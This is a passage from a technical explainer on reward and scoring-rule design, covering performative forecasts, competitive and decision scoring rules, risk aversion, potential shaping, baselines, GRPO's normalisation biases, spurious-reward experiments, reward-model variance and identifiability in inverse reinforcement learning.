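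If there are several fixed points, a bonus may still affect which one an honest forecaster chooses. Under the quadratic rule, honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% for a run on the bank have expected scores of 0.91, 0.76 and 0.91. A bonus of 1 for a run raises these to 1.01, 1.36 and 1.81, so the forecaster would prefer the 90% forecast, which makes a run most likely.

One solution is to change how the forecaster learns. In *repeated risk minimisation*, a program publishes a forecast, observes what happens, and then finds the forecast that would have scored best if those probabilities had been fixed. In the 70% example, a first forecast of 20% leads to a 60% chance of a run. The next forecast is therefore 60%, which leads to a 68% chance, and a forecast of 68% then leads to 69.6%. The forecasts approach 70%, and adding an outcome-only term makes no difference, because each step treats the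 probabilities as fixed. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast affects which one the program reaches, but the program does not select the one with the highest score.

Chan suggests paying the forecaster a constant amount and penalising dishonest forecasts that an audit finds. The forecaster then gains nothing by making events more predictable. However, the audit must be more likely to catch larger errors, which requires some independent knowledge of the true probability. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

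### Subtracting a rival's score

A forecast often affects the outcome because someone uses it to choose an action. That person could ask for a separate forecast for each action, but a forecaster can still affect which action they take.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. The first action has a 50% chance of a good outcome, and the second has a 25% chance. The forecaster earns the logarithmic score for whichever action the decision maker takes. An honest forecaster has an expected score of ln 0.5 = −0.69, because the decision maker takes the first action. If the forecaster says that the first action has a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second. Its outcome is easier to predict, so an honest forecast for it has an expected score of −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can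 prevent this incentive to lie with a single forecaster, if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and give each one their own score minus the average score of the others, as in a competitive scoring rule. This subtraction didn't change the best report for weather forecasts, but it does here, because the rival's score also depends on the action. If both forecasters are honest about the chosen action, each expects a net score of 0 whichever action it is, so neither gains from a more predictable one. The rival's score works like the entry fee in the two-town example, which cancelled the advantage of choosing a rainy town.

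The decision maker also needs a rule for disagreements. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision maker is *optimistic* and uses the most favourable forecast for each action. The table compares three strategies against a rival who is always honest.

| Forecaster's strategy | Action and expected score, alone | Action and expected score, with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Honest about both actions | First, −0.69 | First, **0** |
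| Say 20% for the first action | Second, **−0.56** | First, −0.22 |
| Say 90% for the second action | Second, −1.75 | Second, −1.19 |

In the second row, the decision maker still takes the first action because the rival forecasts 50%, so lying only loses the forecaster points. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and all forecasters are honest about it. He also proves that any rule that achieves this while treating actions, outcomes and forecasters symmetrically must be zero-sum, so adding an unrelated outcome-only payment would remove this guarantee.

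The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that the rival wrongly believes the second action has a 45% chance of success, and that the decision maker averages the two forecasts. With honest reports, the averages are 50% and 35%, so the decision maker takes the first action and both forecasters expect a score of 0. But the better informed forecaster could report 10% for the first action. The average for that action would fall to 30%, and the decision maker would take the second action, where this forecaster expects to beat the rival by 0.09. The forecaster isn't penalised for the false report, because the first action is never taken.

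The incentive to be honest about actions the decision maker does not take is also weak. The decision maker can strengthen it by sometimes choosing at random, and Hudson shows that this random choice can be limited to acceptable actions.

Hudson tested the method on small simulated problems with eight actions and eight outcomes, and designed the training to let the models learn from their influence on the decision. Models trained with the ordinary score became better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but worse at predicting the others, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy and results kept rising. This held even when two versions of a model made slightly different predictions, which is some evidence that the method tolerates small differences in information. No one has yet tested it in a realistic setting.

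### Advice that selects an action

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* considers a single expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and a decision maker who follows the recommendation. Paying the expert by the Brier score would again favour predictable actions. If the best action leads to ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action always leads to the same one, then under the paper's version of the rule an honest forecast earns 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

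Unlike Hudson, they assume that the decision maker can assign each outcome a number for how good it is, called its *utility*. They prove that, apart from some edge cases, a rule can reward honest recommendations only if the expert's payment is a fixed amount plus a non-negative multiple of the utility achieved. Both the amount and the multiple may depend on the expert's report. With an ordinary scoring rule, the decision maker can add any function of the outcome, but here they can add only a constant and a multiple of the utility. Such a rule can encourage an honest estimate of the expected utility, but not of anything else about the outcome, such as its variance.

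These rules amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Let y be the utility achieved and m the expert's estimate of it. One simple rule for positive utilities pays the expert m·y − m²/2, which is like buying m shares for a total price of m²/2. If the recommended action has an expected utility of 3, the expert does best by reporting 3 and expects to receive 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. Recommending an action that is certain to yield a utility of 2 would earn the expert only 2, even though its outcome is easier to predict.

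The RLCR reward is twice this payment. The action is the model's answer, and the utility is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² = 2c − c² and a wrong one earns −c², so stating a confidence of c is like buying 2c shares in the answer for c². The Brier score alone gives the model 2c − 1 shares. This number is negative when the confidence is below 0.5, so the model then profits if its answer is wrong. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise conclude that groups of experts should not be able to bet against the project they are advising on.

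The main limitation is that the decision maker must be able to measure utility. A company can use its profits, but the results of a medical treatment or a public policy are much harder to quantify. Hudson's rule needs only a ranking of the possible forecasts, but it requires a second forecaster with the same information.

### Risk aversion and outside stakes

Outcome-only terms can also matter when the forecaster has no influence on the outcome. The earlier proof relied on an extra pound being worth the same to the forecaster whether or not it rains. This can fail for a *risk-averse* forecaster, who values an extra pound more when they have less money.

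Risk aversion can distort forecasts even without an added term. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success. The analyst earns 100 × [1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest report pays 93.75 for success and 43.75 for failure, an average of 81.25, while a report of 50% always pays 75. A sufficiently cautious analyst prefers the certain 75, so the quadratic rule gives that analyst a reason to report closer to 50%.

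Liu and Saona study people with *exponential utility*, who value a payment of z at −e^{−θz}, where a larger θ means more risk aversion. Their best report minimises the expected value of e^{−θS(r, x)}, where S(r, x) is the payment. An organiser who knows θ can start with an ordinary rule written as a positive penalty and pay −1/θ times the penalty's logarithm. With θ = 1, for example, the penalty 1 + (r − x)² becomes the payment −ln(1 + (r − x)²), and honest reporting is best again.

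Adding h(x) to such a payment multiplies e^{−θS(r, x)} by e^{−θh(x)}. This has the same effect as the multiplying factor w(x) in the section on scoring rules, so a forecaster with belief p reports

p·e^{−θh(1)} / (p·e^{−θh(1)} + (1 − p)·e^{−θh(0)}).

Suppose θ = 1, and the organiser adds 1 to the payment if it rains and nothing if it is dry. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 50% should report 0.37 / (0.37 + 1), or about 27%. The forecaster will be better off if it rains, so extra money is worth more on a dry day. A lower report moves some of the payment to dry days. With the logarithmic payment above, the forecaster values the 27% report as much as a guaranteed payment of 0.20, and the honest report as much as a guaranteed 0.16.

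A constant h still leaves the report honest. Liu and Saona note that exponential utility is the only strictly risk-averse expected utility under which adding a fixed amount never changes the ranking of gambles. For other risk-averse people, even a fixed participation fee might change the best report.

The term h can also come from outside the organiser's scheme. A farmer whose crops need rain, for example, already earns much more if it rains, whatever forecast he gives. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, a 1988 paper by Kadane and Robert Winkler reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), examines such outside stakes and compares scoring rules with other methods, including one that pays in lottery tickets.

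| Forecaster | Scoring rule | Lottery tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Values every extra pound equally | Honest | Honest |
| Does not, but has no outside stakes | Honest only in the limit of very small payments | Honest |
| Does not, and has outside stakes | May be dishonest | May be dishonest |

Lottery tickets help because the forecaster either wins the prize or doesn't, so even a very risk-averse forecaster does best by maximising the chance of winning. This no longer holds if the forecaster has outside stakes in the weather, because the prize may then be worth more to them on a dry day than on a rainy one.

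Small payments do not remove the distortion from outside stakes either. If a farmer with θ = 1 earns 1 more when it rains, the weights e^{−θh(x)} depend only on that income, not on the size of the scoring payments. Even under a quadratic rule that pays fractions of a penny, a farmer who thinks the chance of rain is 50% should report about 27%. An organiser who knew both θ and the farmer's stakes could work back from the report to the 50%.

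An organiser who doesn't know θ can learn very little from payments that depend only on the report and the outcome. Liu and Saona prove that if such a rule is proper for every level of risk aversion, then, except for reports of complete certainty, it either ignores the report or works like the zero-one rule. From the zero-one rule, the organiser can learn which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely, but not how much more likely.

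## Does a change that preserves incentives also preserve learning?

A learner can train at very different speeds on two rewards that have the same best policy. Designers rely on this when they use potential shaping, which cannot change the best policy but may help the learner find it sooner. Training algorithms also transform rewards, and some of these transformations change what the learner ends up doing.

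### Shaping as a different starting guess

An agent that uses *Q-learning* keeps an estimate of every Q-value. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, it corrects its estimate for the action it took by a fraction α, the learning rate, of the error

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where max Q(s′, a′) is its highest estimate in the new state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such agents. One receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ. The other receives only the original rewards, but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates in each state s. If both have the same experiences and the same learning rate, they make exactly the same corrections.

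The earlier example with states A and B shows why. The discount factor is 0.9, Φ(A) is 0 and Φ(B) is 5. Suppose α is 0.5, and the agent goes from A to B, earning 0, and then finishes, earning 2.

| | Shaped rewards, estimates start at 0 | Original rewards, estimates start at Φ | Original rewards, estimates start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error after going to B | 4.5 + 0 − 0 = 4.5 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 0 |
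| New estimate for going | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Error after finishing | −3 + 0 − 0 = −3 | 2 + 0 − 5 = −3 | 2 |
| New estimate for finishing | −1.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Estimate for going back | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Finishing minus going back | **−1.5** | **−1.5** | **1** |

The shaping term enters the error through the reward in the first column and through the starting estimates in the second. The two agents' estimates in B always differ by 5, but this difference does not affect the choice between finishing and going back. By Wiewiora's second theorem, the two agents choose their next action with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between Q-values. Most common methods of choosing actions meet this condition.

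Here the potential hurts learning at first. B's true value is 2, so a potential of 5 makes finishing look poor, and an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will go back to A on its next visit, while the agent without shaping already prefers to finish. High starting estimates can also help, because they make untried actions attractive. Wiewiora cites earlier results that an agent in a deterministic environment may need exponentially many steps to find a goal if its estimates start too low, but only polynomially many if they start high.

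Even a perfect potential may not help an agent whose estimates start at the wrong values. If Φ is the optimal value of each state, every optimal action in a deterministic environment has a shaped reward of zero. An agent whose estimates all start at zero learns nothing from trying an optimal action, because the action's estimate stays at zero, the same as for untried actions. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a 25 × 25 grid to demonstrate that starting estimates matter. Starting slightly below zero solves the problem, because an optimal action's estimate then rises above the rest as soon as the agent tries it.

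*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, and cites a 2022 proof that some forms of shaping speed up agents that learn a model of their environment. Wiewiora also notes that shaping may still be useful when there are too many states to store in a table.

### Baselines change the noise but not the average

A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly. After the learner takes action a in state s and gets a return R, the method changes θ in proportion to R·∇log π(a|s), where ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. The update therefore depends on the size of the return, not just on how it compares with other returns.

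Suppose the method subtracts a *baseline* b(s) from the return, which can depend on the state but not on the action. Since ∇log π is ∇π divided by π, the average effect of the baseline is

Σ π(a|s)·b(s)·∇log π(a|s) = b(s)·Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s)·∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over the actions. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the same proof for language models, where the state is the question plus the response so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word.

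For example, suppose a policy chooses action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2. The reward is 101 for A and 100 for B. If θ is the log-odds of choosing A, then ∇log π is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B.

| Baseline | Update after A | Update after B | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 | −80 | 0.16 | 40.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 100.8, the average reward | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
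| 200 | −19.8 | 80 | 0.16 | 39.9 |

The average update is the same in every row, but the amount of noise differs. The learner needs about 63,000 samples with no baseline, and two or three with the average reward as the baseline, to bring the typical error in its estimate of the average update down to the size of the update itself.

Potential shaping also acts as a baseline. It lowers the return from each state s by Φ(s), as the telescoping proof showed, so it is equivalent to subtracting b(s) = Φ(s). A prompt-only term, which adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, also leaves the average update unchanged. A badly chosen term could still make training much slower, unless the algorithm subtracts it.

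### What GRPO does to the rewards

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero model, standardises the rewards within a group of G responses to a prompt by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean reward of a group of G responses is almost neutral. Each response's own reward has weight 1/G in the mean, so the mean is not quite a baseline. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the result is on average (G − 1)/G times the true advantage. With four responses, updates are three quarters of their proper size, which a larger learning rate can offset. RLOO removes this factor by subtracting the mean reward of the *other* responses, as a competitive scoring rule subtracts the mean score of the other forecasters.

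Dividing by the standard deviation gives prompts different weights, so it is not neutral. Suppose each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0, in groups of 16. If one answer is right, subtracting the mean leaves it with 0.94, and dividing raises this to 3.87. If eight are right, dividing raises each from 0.5 to 1. The single right answer now counts almost four times as much as each right answer on the easier prompt, up from about twice as much before dividing.

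GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. With large groups, this gives a prompt that the model solves with probability p a weight of √(p(1 − p)), compared with p(1 − p) without the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) applies these formulas to 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates. Extremely easy or hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it. *DisCO* (2025) points out that the weights still depend on difficulty without the division. But the weight p(1 − p) comes from maximising average accuracy, so it doesn't distort that goal.

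Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes GRPO's goal. In the large-group limit, GRPO follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), summed over prompts, instead of the gradient of p, the success rate on each prompt. Both increase with p, so a model that can solve every prompt has the same best policy under either objective. A model with limited capacity may have to choose which prompts to improve on. Raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 5% adds 0.25 to GRPO's objective, while raising another's from 50% to 60% adds only 0.20, even though the second change improves average accuracy more.

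Liu and colleagues identify a further bias in GRPO, which also divides each response's contribution by its length. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token wrong answer, so training favors longer wrong answers. Their alternative, *Dr. GRPO*, drops both divisions. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method on mathematics problems. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, and found that all of them divide by length even though PPO's formula does not.

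These corrections may not improve accuracy. In a direct comparison on a small Qwen2.5 model, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports average scores across eight mathematics benchmarks of 34.24% for GRPO and 34.23% for Dr. GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 43.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a record for its size at the time, but that result does not show how much the corrections contributed.

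### Overconfident forecasts

The division harms learning much more when the model has to forecast uncertain events. Suppose the chance of rain is 70%, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is the logarithmic score, so training should favor 0.7.

| | If it rains | If it is dry | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | **−0.61** |
| Score of 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
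| 0.7, minus the mean | −0.13 | 0.55 | **0.08** |
| 0.9, minus the mean | 0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| 0.7, after dividing | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 0.9, after dividing | 1 | −1 | **0.4** |

After the mean is subtracted, the honest forecast still scores higher on average. The division then makes the large loss on a dry day count no more than the small gain on a rainy one, so the exaggerated forecast scores higher on average.

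This is the multiplying factor w(x) from the section on scoring rules, where w(x) is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the scores for outcome x. With these two forecasts, the best report is about 91%. Once the model's forecasts cluster around 91%, the scores vary about ten times as much on dry days as on rainy ones. That moves the best report to about 96%, and it keeps rising towards 100% as the process repeats.

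Bereket and Leskovec saw this happen in two experiments. In one, a simulation, they sorted 10,000 yes-or-no questions into 20 categories, each with its own probability of "yes". A simple program learned to choose a forecast between 1% and 99% for each category. In the other, the language model Qwen3-4B forecast whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, and real laboratory data determined the reward.

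| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, training with GRPO pushed forecasts to 99% for every category with a true probability above 50%, and to 1% for every category below it. Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. The reward was strictly proper in every row, so a designer who checked only the scoring rule would have missed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the Brier score has a similar bias, though they did not train a model with it.

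### Learning from random rewards

If a coin toss decides each response's reward, every response has the same expected reward, so all policies are optimal and the expected policy gradient is zero. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that such rewards could greatly improve a model's performance in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, where its accuracy before training was 49.4%.

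| Reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 29.1 |
| 1 for matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| 1 for matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| 1 or 0 at random | 21.4 |
| 1 for putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Ordinary Qwen2.5 models improved with most of these rewards, but Llama and OLMo models usually improved little or got worse when the reward was unrelated to correctness.

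Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with at most 35% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code to as much as 95.6%. Making the untrained model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, while the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by more than 20 points.

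In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the way random rewards strengthen a habit to *clipping*, a safeguard that GRPO takes from PPO. The first version left the mechanism open. When an update has raised a token's probability by 20%, clipping removes any incentive to raise it further until the model writes new responses. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore gain 0.1 before clipping takes effect, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. This could favour whatever the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, though some runs improved by chance.

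Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to stronger models because these produce fewer wrong answers that could be randomly rewarded. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help.

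Others suspect that the model's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It completed none from a benchmark released after the model. They then trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards helped but random ones gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains from spurious rewards to memorised answers, and identifies layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall.

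The prompt template may explain part of the gain without memory or clipping. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any further training, scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard template and 69.0% with no template. Most of the 21-point gain from random rewards could therefore come from undoing the template's harm, as Wu and colleagues also suggest.

However, memorised test questions can't explain every improvement from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got improvements on synthetic arithmetic problems. (Chen and colleagues had reported gains in a version of Llama, but the models behind it had also been exposed to MATH-500 problems.) Mao and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, after training on more specialised material. They trained both on identical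 responses with identical random rewards, 16 times for each combination.

| Version | Accuracy before | Average gain, earlier version's responses | Average gain, later version's responses | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 13.7 points | 80.0% |

The number of wrong answers rewarded by luck was the same for both versions, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version had abilities it wasn't yet using, and that random rewards can lead it to use them in some runs if the prompt gives enough cues about the task. To test the role of the prompt, they trained a still later version, which began at 20.5% accuracy, on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run reached 68.5%. With random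 tokens alone, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

A zero expected gradient means only that the first step is zero on average. Each run still changes the model, and a model that starts at 13.5% accuracy can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain many more. Average accuracy can therefore rise even if the steps have no preferred direction. This also makes the best run a poor guide, since one run gained 66.5 points while the averages were 4.5 and 13.7.

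The cause may differ between models, but there is less dispute about how to test a new training reward. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML 2026 recommends testing any such reward on several model families and comparing it with a random reward. A rise in accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math alone is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

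When developers can't check answers automatically, they often train a reward model to score them and judge it by its *accuracy*, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how fast a language model will learn. Learning speed also depends on the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the responses the language model currently gives.

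Suppose two reward models score three possible responses, one good, one fair and one awful. The first gives them 1, 0 and −1, and the second gives them 1, 0.99 and −1. Both rank every pair correctly. A strong language model produces these responses with probabilities of 50%, 49.9% and 0.1%, and a weak one with probabilities of 0.1%, 50% and 49.9%.

| | Reward variance, strong model | Reward variance, weak model |
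|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | **0.252** | 0.252 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.004 | **0.990** |

Reward model 2 barely separates the two responses that the strong model usually gives, so the strong model gets almost no signal from it. But it separates responses sharply where the weak model most needs a signal. Which reward model works best therefore depends on the model being trained.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 63, as in the strong model's column, makes this minimum time about four times as long. The bound applies to gains in the true quality of the responses as well as to gains in the reward model's scores. They also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, training with a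 perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses incorrectly.

The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support their conclusions. In some cases, a language model improved more with an imperfect reward model than with the true reward, because the imperfect model's rewards had higher variance.

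Adding a term that depends only on the prompt changes neither accuracy nor reward variance. Multiplying all the scores by c also leaves accuracy unchanged but multiplies the variance by c², so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling can't fix reward model 2, because its range is already the same as reward model 1's. If a group contained only good and fair responses, GRPO's division would enlarge the 0.01 gap between them, but it would enlarge any errors of that size just as much.

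## How much of a reward can be recovered from behaviour and comparisons?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that explains an expert's behaviour. Economists have a similar method called *dynamic discrete choice*. In 1987, John Rust used Harold Zurcher's decisions about when to replace bus engines to estimate the costs, or negative rewards, behind them. A record of the decisions is enough to imitate Zurcher, but we need the rewards to predict how he would respond if engines wore out faster.

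In a simplified version of the problem, an engine is either new or worn, and each month an operator either runs it or replaces it. The next month, the engine is worn if the operator ran it and new if the operator replaced it. The discount factor is 0.5. The operator replaces new engines 10% of the time and worn engines 50% of the time. Many different rewards would explain this behaviour.

### One model under two names

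Economists attribute the variation in the operator's choices to *shocks*, random gains or losses that the operator sees but the analyst does not. For example, a mechanic might happen to be available one month. The operator picks the action with the highest sum of Q-value and shock. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value.

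In *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the probabilities of its actions and earns a bonus equal to their *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable they are. This bonus replaces the shocks, and the best probabilities are again proportional to the exponentials of the Q-values.

Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0. Both models predict that the agent chooses them with probabilities of 73% and 27%, and both give the choice an average value of log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31, which is 0.31 more than the better action's Q-value. In the economists' model, the extra 0.31 comes from picking each action when its shock is favourable. In the other model, the agent loses 0.27 by sometimes taking the worse action and gains 0.58 from the entropy bonus.

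With shocks of average zero and standard scale, and an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, both models reduce to the same three equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The sum runs over the actions, and E is the average over next states. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that these equations have exactly one solution for each reward. The two models therefore predict the same behaviour, so no record of states and actions can show which is right.

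This agent differs slightly from the noisily rational agent in the first section because it allows for its own future randomness. The earlier agent used the optimal policy's advantages, so it planned as if it would make no mistakes later. Skalse and colleagues prove that exactly the same changes to the reward are undetectable from either agent's behaviour.

### What behaviour leaves open

Potential shaping does not change this kind of behaviour. Suppose we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and subtract Φ(s) from V(s) and from every Q-value in state s. In the first equation, the γE[Φ(s′)] from the new reward cancels the −γE[Φ(s′)] from the new values, so the right side falls by Φ(s), matching the left. In the second, lowering every Q-value in a state by the same amount lowers V(s) by that amount. Since the equations have only one solution, these are the values for the new reward. The policy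 stays the same because the third equation contains only the difference Q − V, which has not changed.

The converse comes from combining the first and third equations:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

If two rewards produce the same policy, subtracting the formula for one from the formula for the other cancels log π(a|s). The two rewards then differ only by potential shaping, with the difference between their value functions as the potential. So if the reward depends only on the state and the action, behaviour determines it up to potential shaping. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for the maximum-entropy model and showed that every choice of V gives a reward that produces the observed policy.

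Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one potential for each state. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the policy leaves S′-redistribution undetermined as well.

Here are three rewards that all make the operator behave in the same way:

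| Engine and action | Probability | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, run | 90% | 3.00 | 3.50 | −0.11 |
| New, replace | 10% | 0 | 0 | −2.30 |
| Worn, run | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| Worn, replace | 50% | 0 | −1 | −0.69 |

Reward B is reward A with a potential of 1 for worn engines. B penalises replacing a worn engine, while A makes it no worse than replacing a new one. Reward C is the logarithm of each action's probability, which always fits the observed behaviour because it makes V zero in every state.

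The three rewards differ only by potential shaping, so the difference in value between any two policies is the same under all three. For example, starting with a new engine, always running it is worth 3.81 more than always replacing it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that an analyst can compare policies using the logarithm of the observed probabilities, without finding the true reward. The comparison has to use the expert's discount factor and transition probabilities. If the discount factor were zero, so that only the current month counted, running a new engine would be better than replacing it by 3.00, 3.50 or 2.20, depending on the reward.

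### What other kinds of data leave open

An analyst can also ask people to compare *trajectories* (whole courses of events from a starting state) or shorter fragments of them. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited observations. The table gives their results for rewards that can depend on the next state.

| Data | What stays open |
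|---|---|
| Behaviour of an optimal expert | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
| Behaviour of a noisily rational expert | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the same shaping and positive scaling |
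| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The same shaping and positive scaling |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |

Rewards for impossible moves are also undetermined in every row, and data from whole trajectories don't constrain rewards for moves the agent can't reach from the start. The first row assumes the expert sometimes takes each optimal action. The noisy rows assume the analyst knows β, which sets how sharply people favour better options. If β is unknown, the reward's positive scale is also undetermined in those rows.

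The conditions on starting states arise because the shaping terms telescope, which changes a trajectory's return by −Φ(s₀). Exact returns would reveal any such change, but comparisons would reveal it only if it differed between starting states. Returns also rule out S′-redistribution among the moves the agent can reach, because each trajectory records which next state occurred.

Comparing fragments reveals more about the reward because a fragment can start anywhere and have any length, including zero. If people prefer one month of running a new engine to an empty fragment 95% of the time, and β is 1, the reward for that month is log(0.95/0.05), or about 3. However, it is unclear what a real person would mean by preferring a month to nothing. If people compared only single moves with each other, their choices would determine the rewards only up to an added constant.

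Noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward than noiseless ones. The usual formula gives the probability of preferring the better of two options as 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the difference between their returns and a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, people prefer the better option 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 2. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how far apart the options are. People who never made mistakes would choose the better option every time in both cases, so their choices would reveal only the order.

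This extra information depends on the formula being right. Suppose people make mistakes 10% of the time, however large the difference. An analyst using the formula would infer a difference of 2.2 between A and B, 2.2 between B and C, and 2.2 between A and C. These numbers are inconsistent, so the analyst could at least notice the problem.

Other errors leave no such sign. Suppose three single moves have rewards of 9, 4 and 0, but people's choices follow the formula with the square roots, 3, 2 and 0, in place of the rewards. The formula then fits the comparisons perfectly but gives the wrong rewards. As in the first section, taking square roots reverses the choice between a sure 4 and a coin toss for 9 or 0. Developers of language models use the same formula to train reward models from comparisons.

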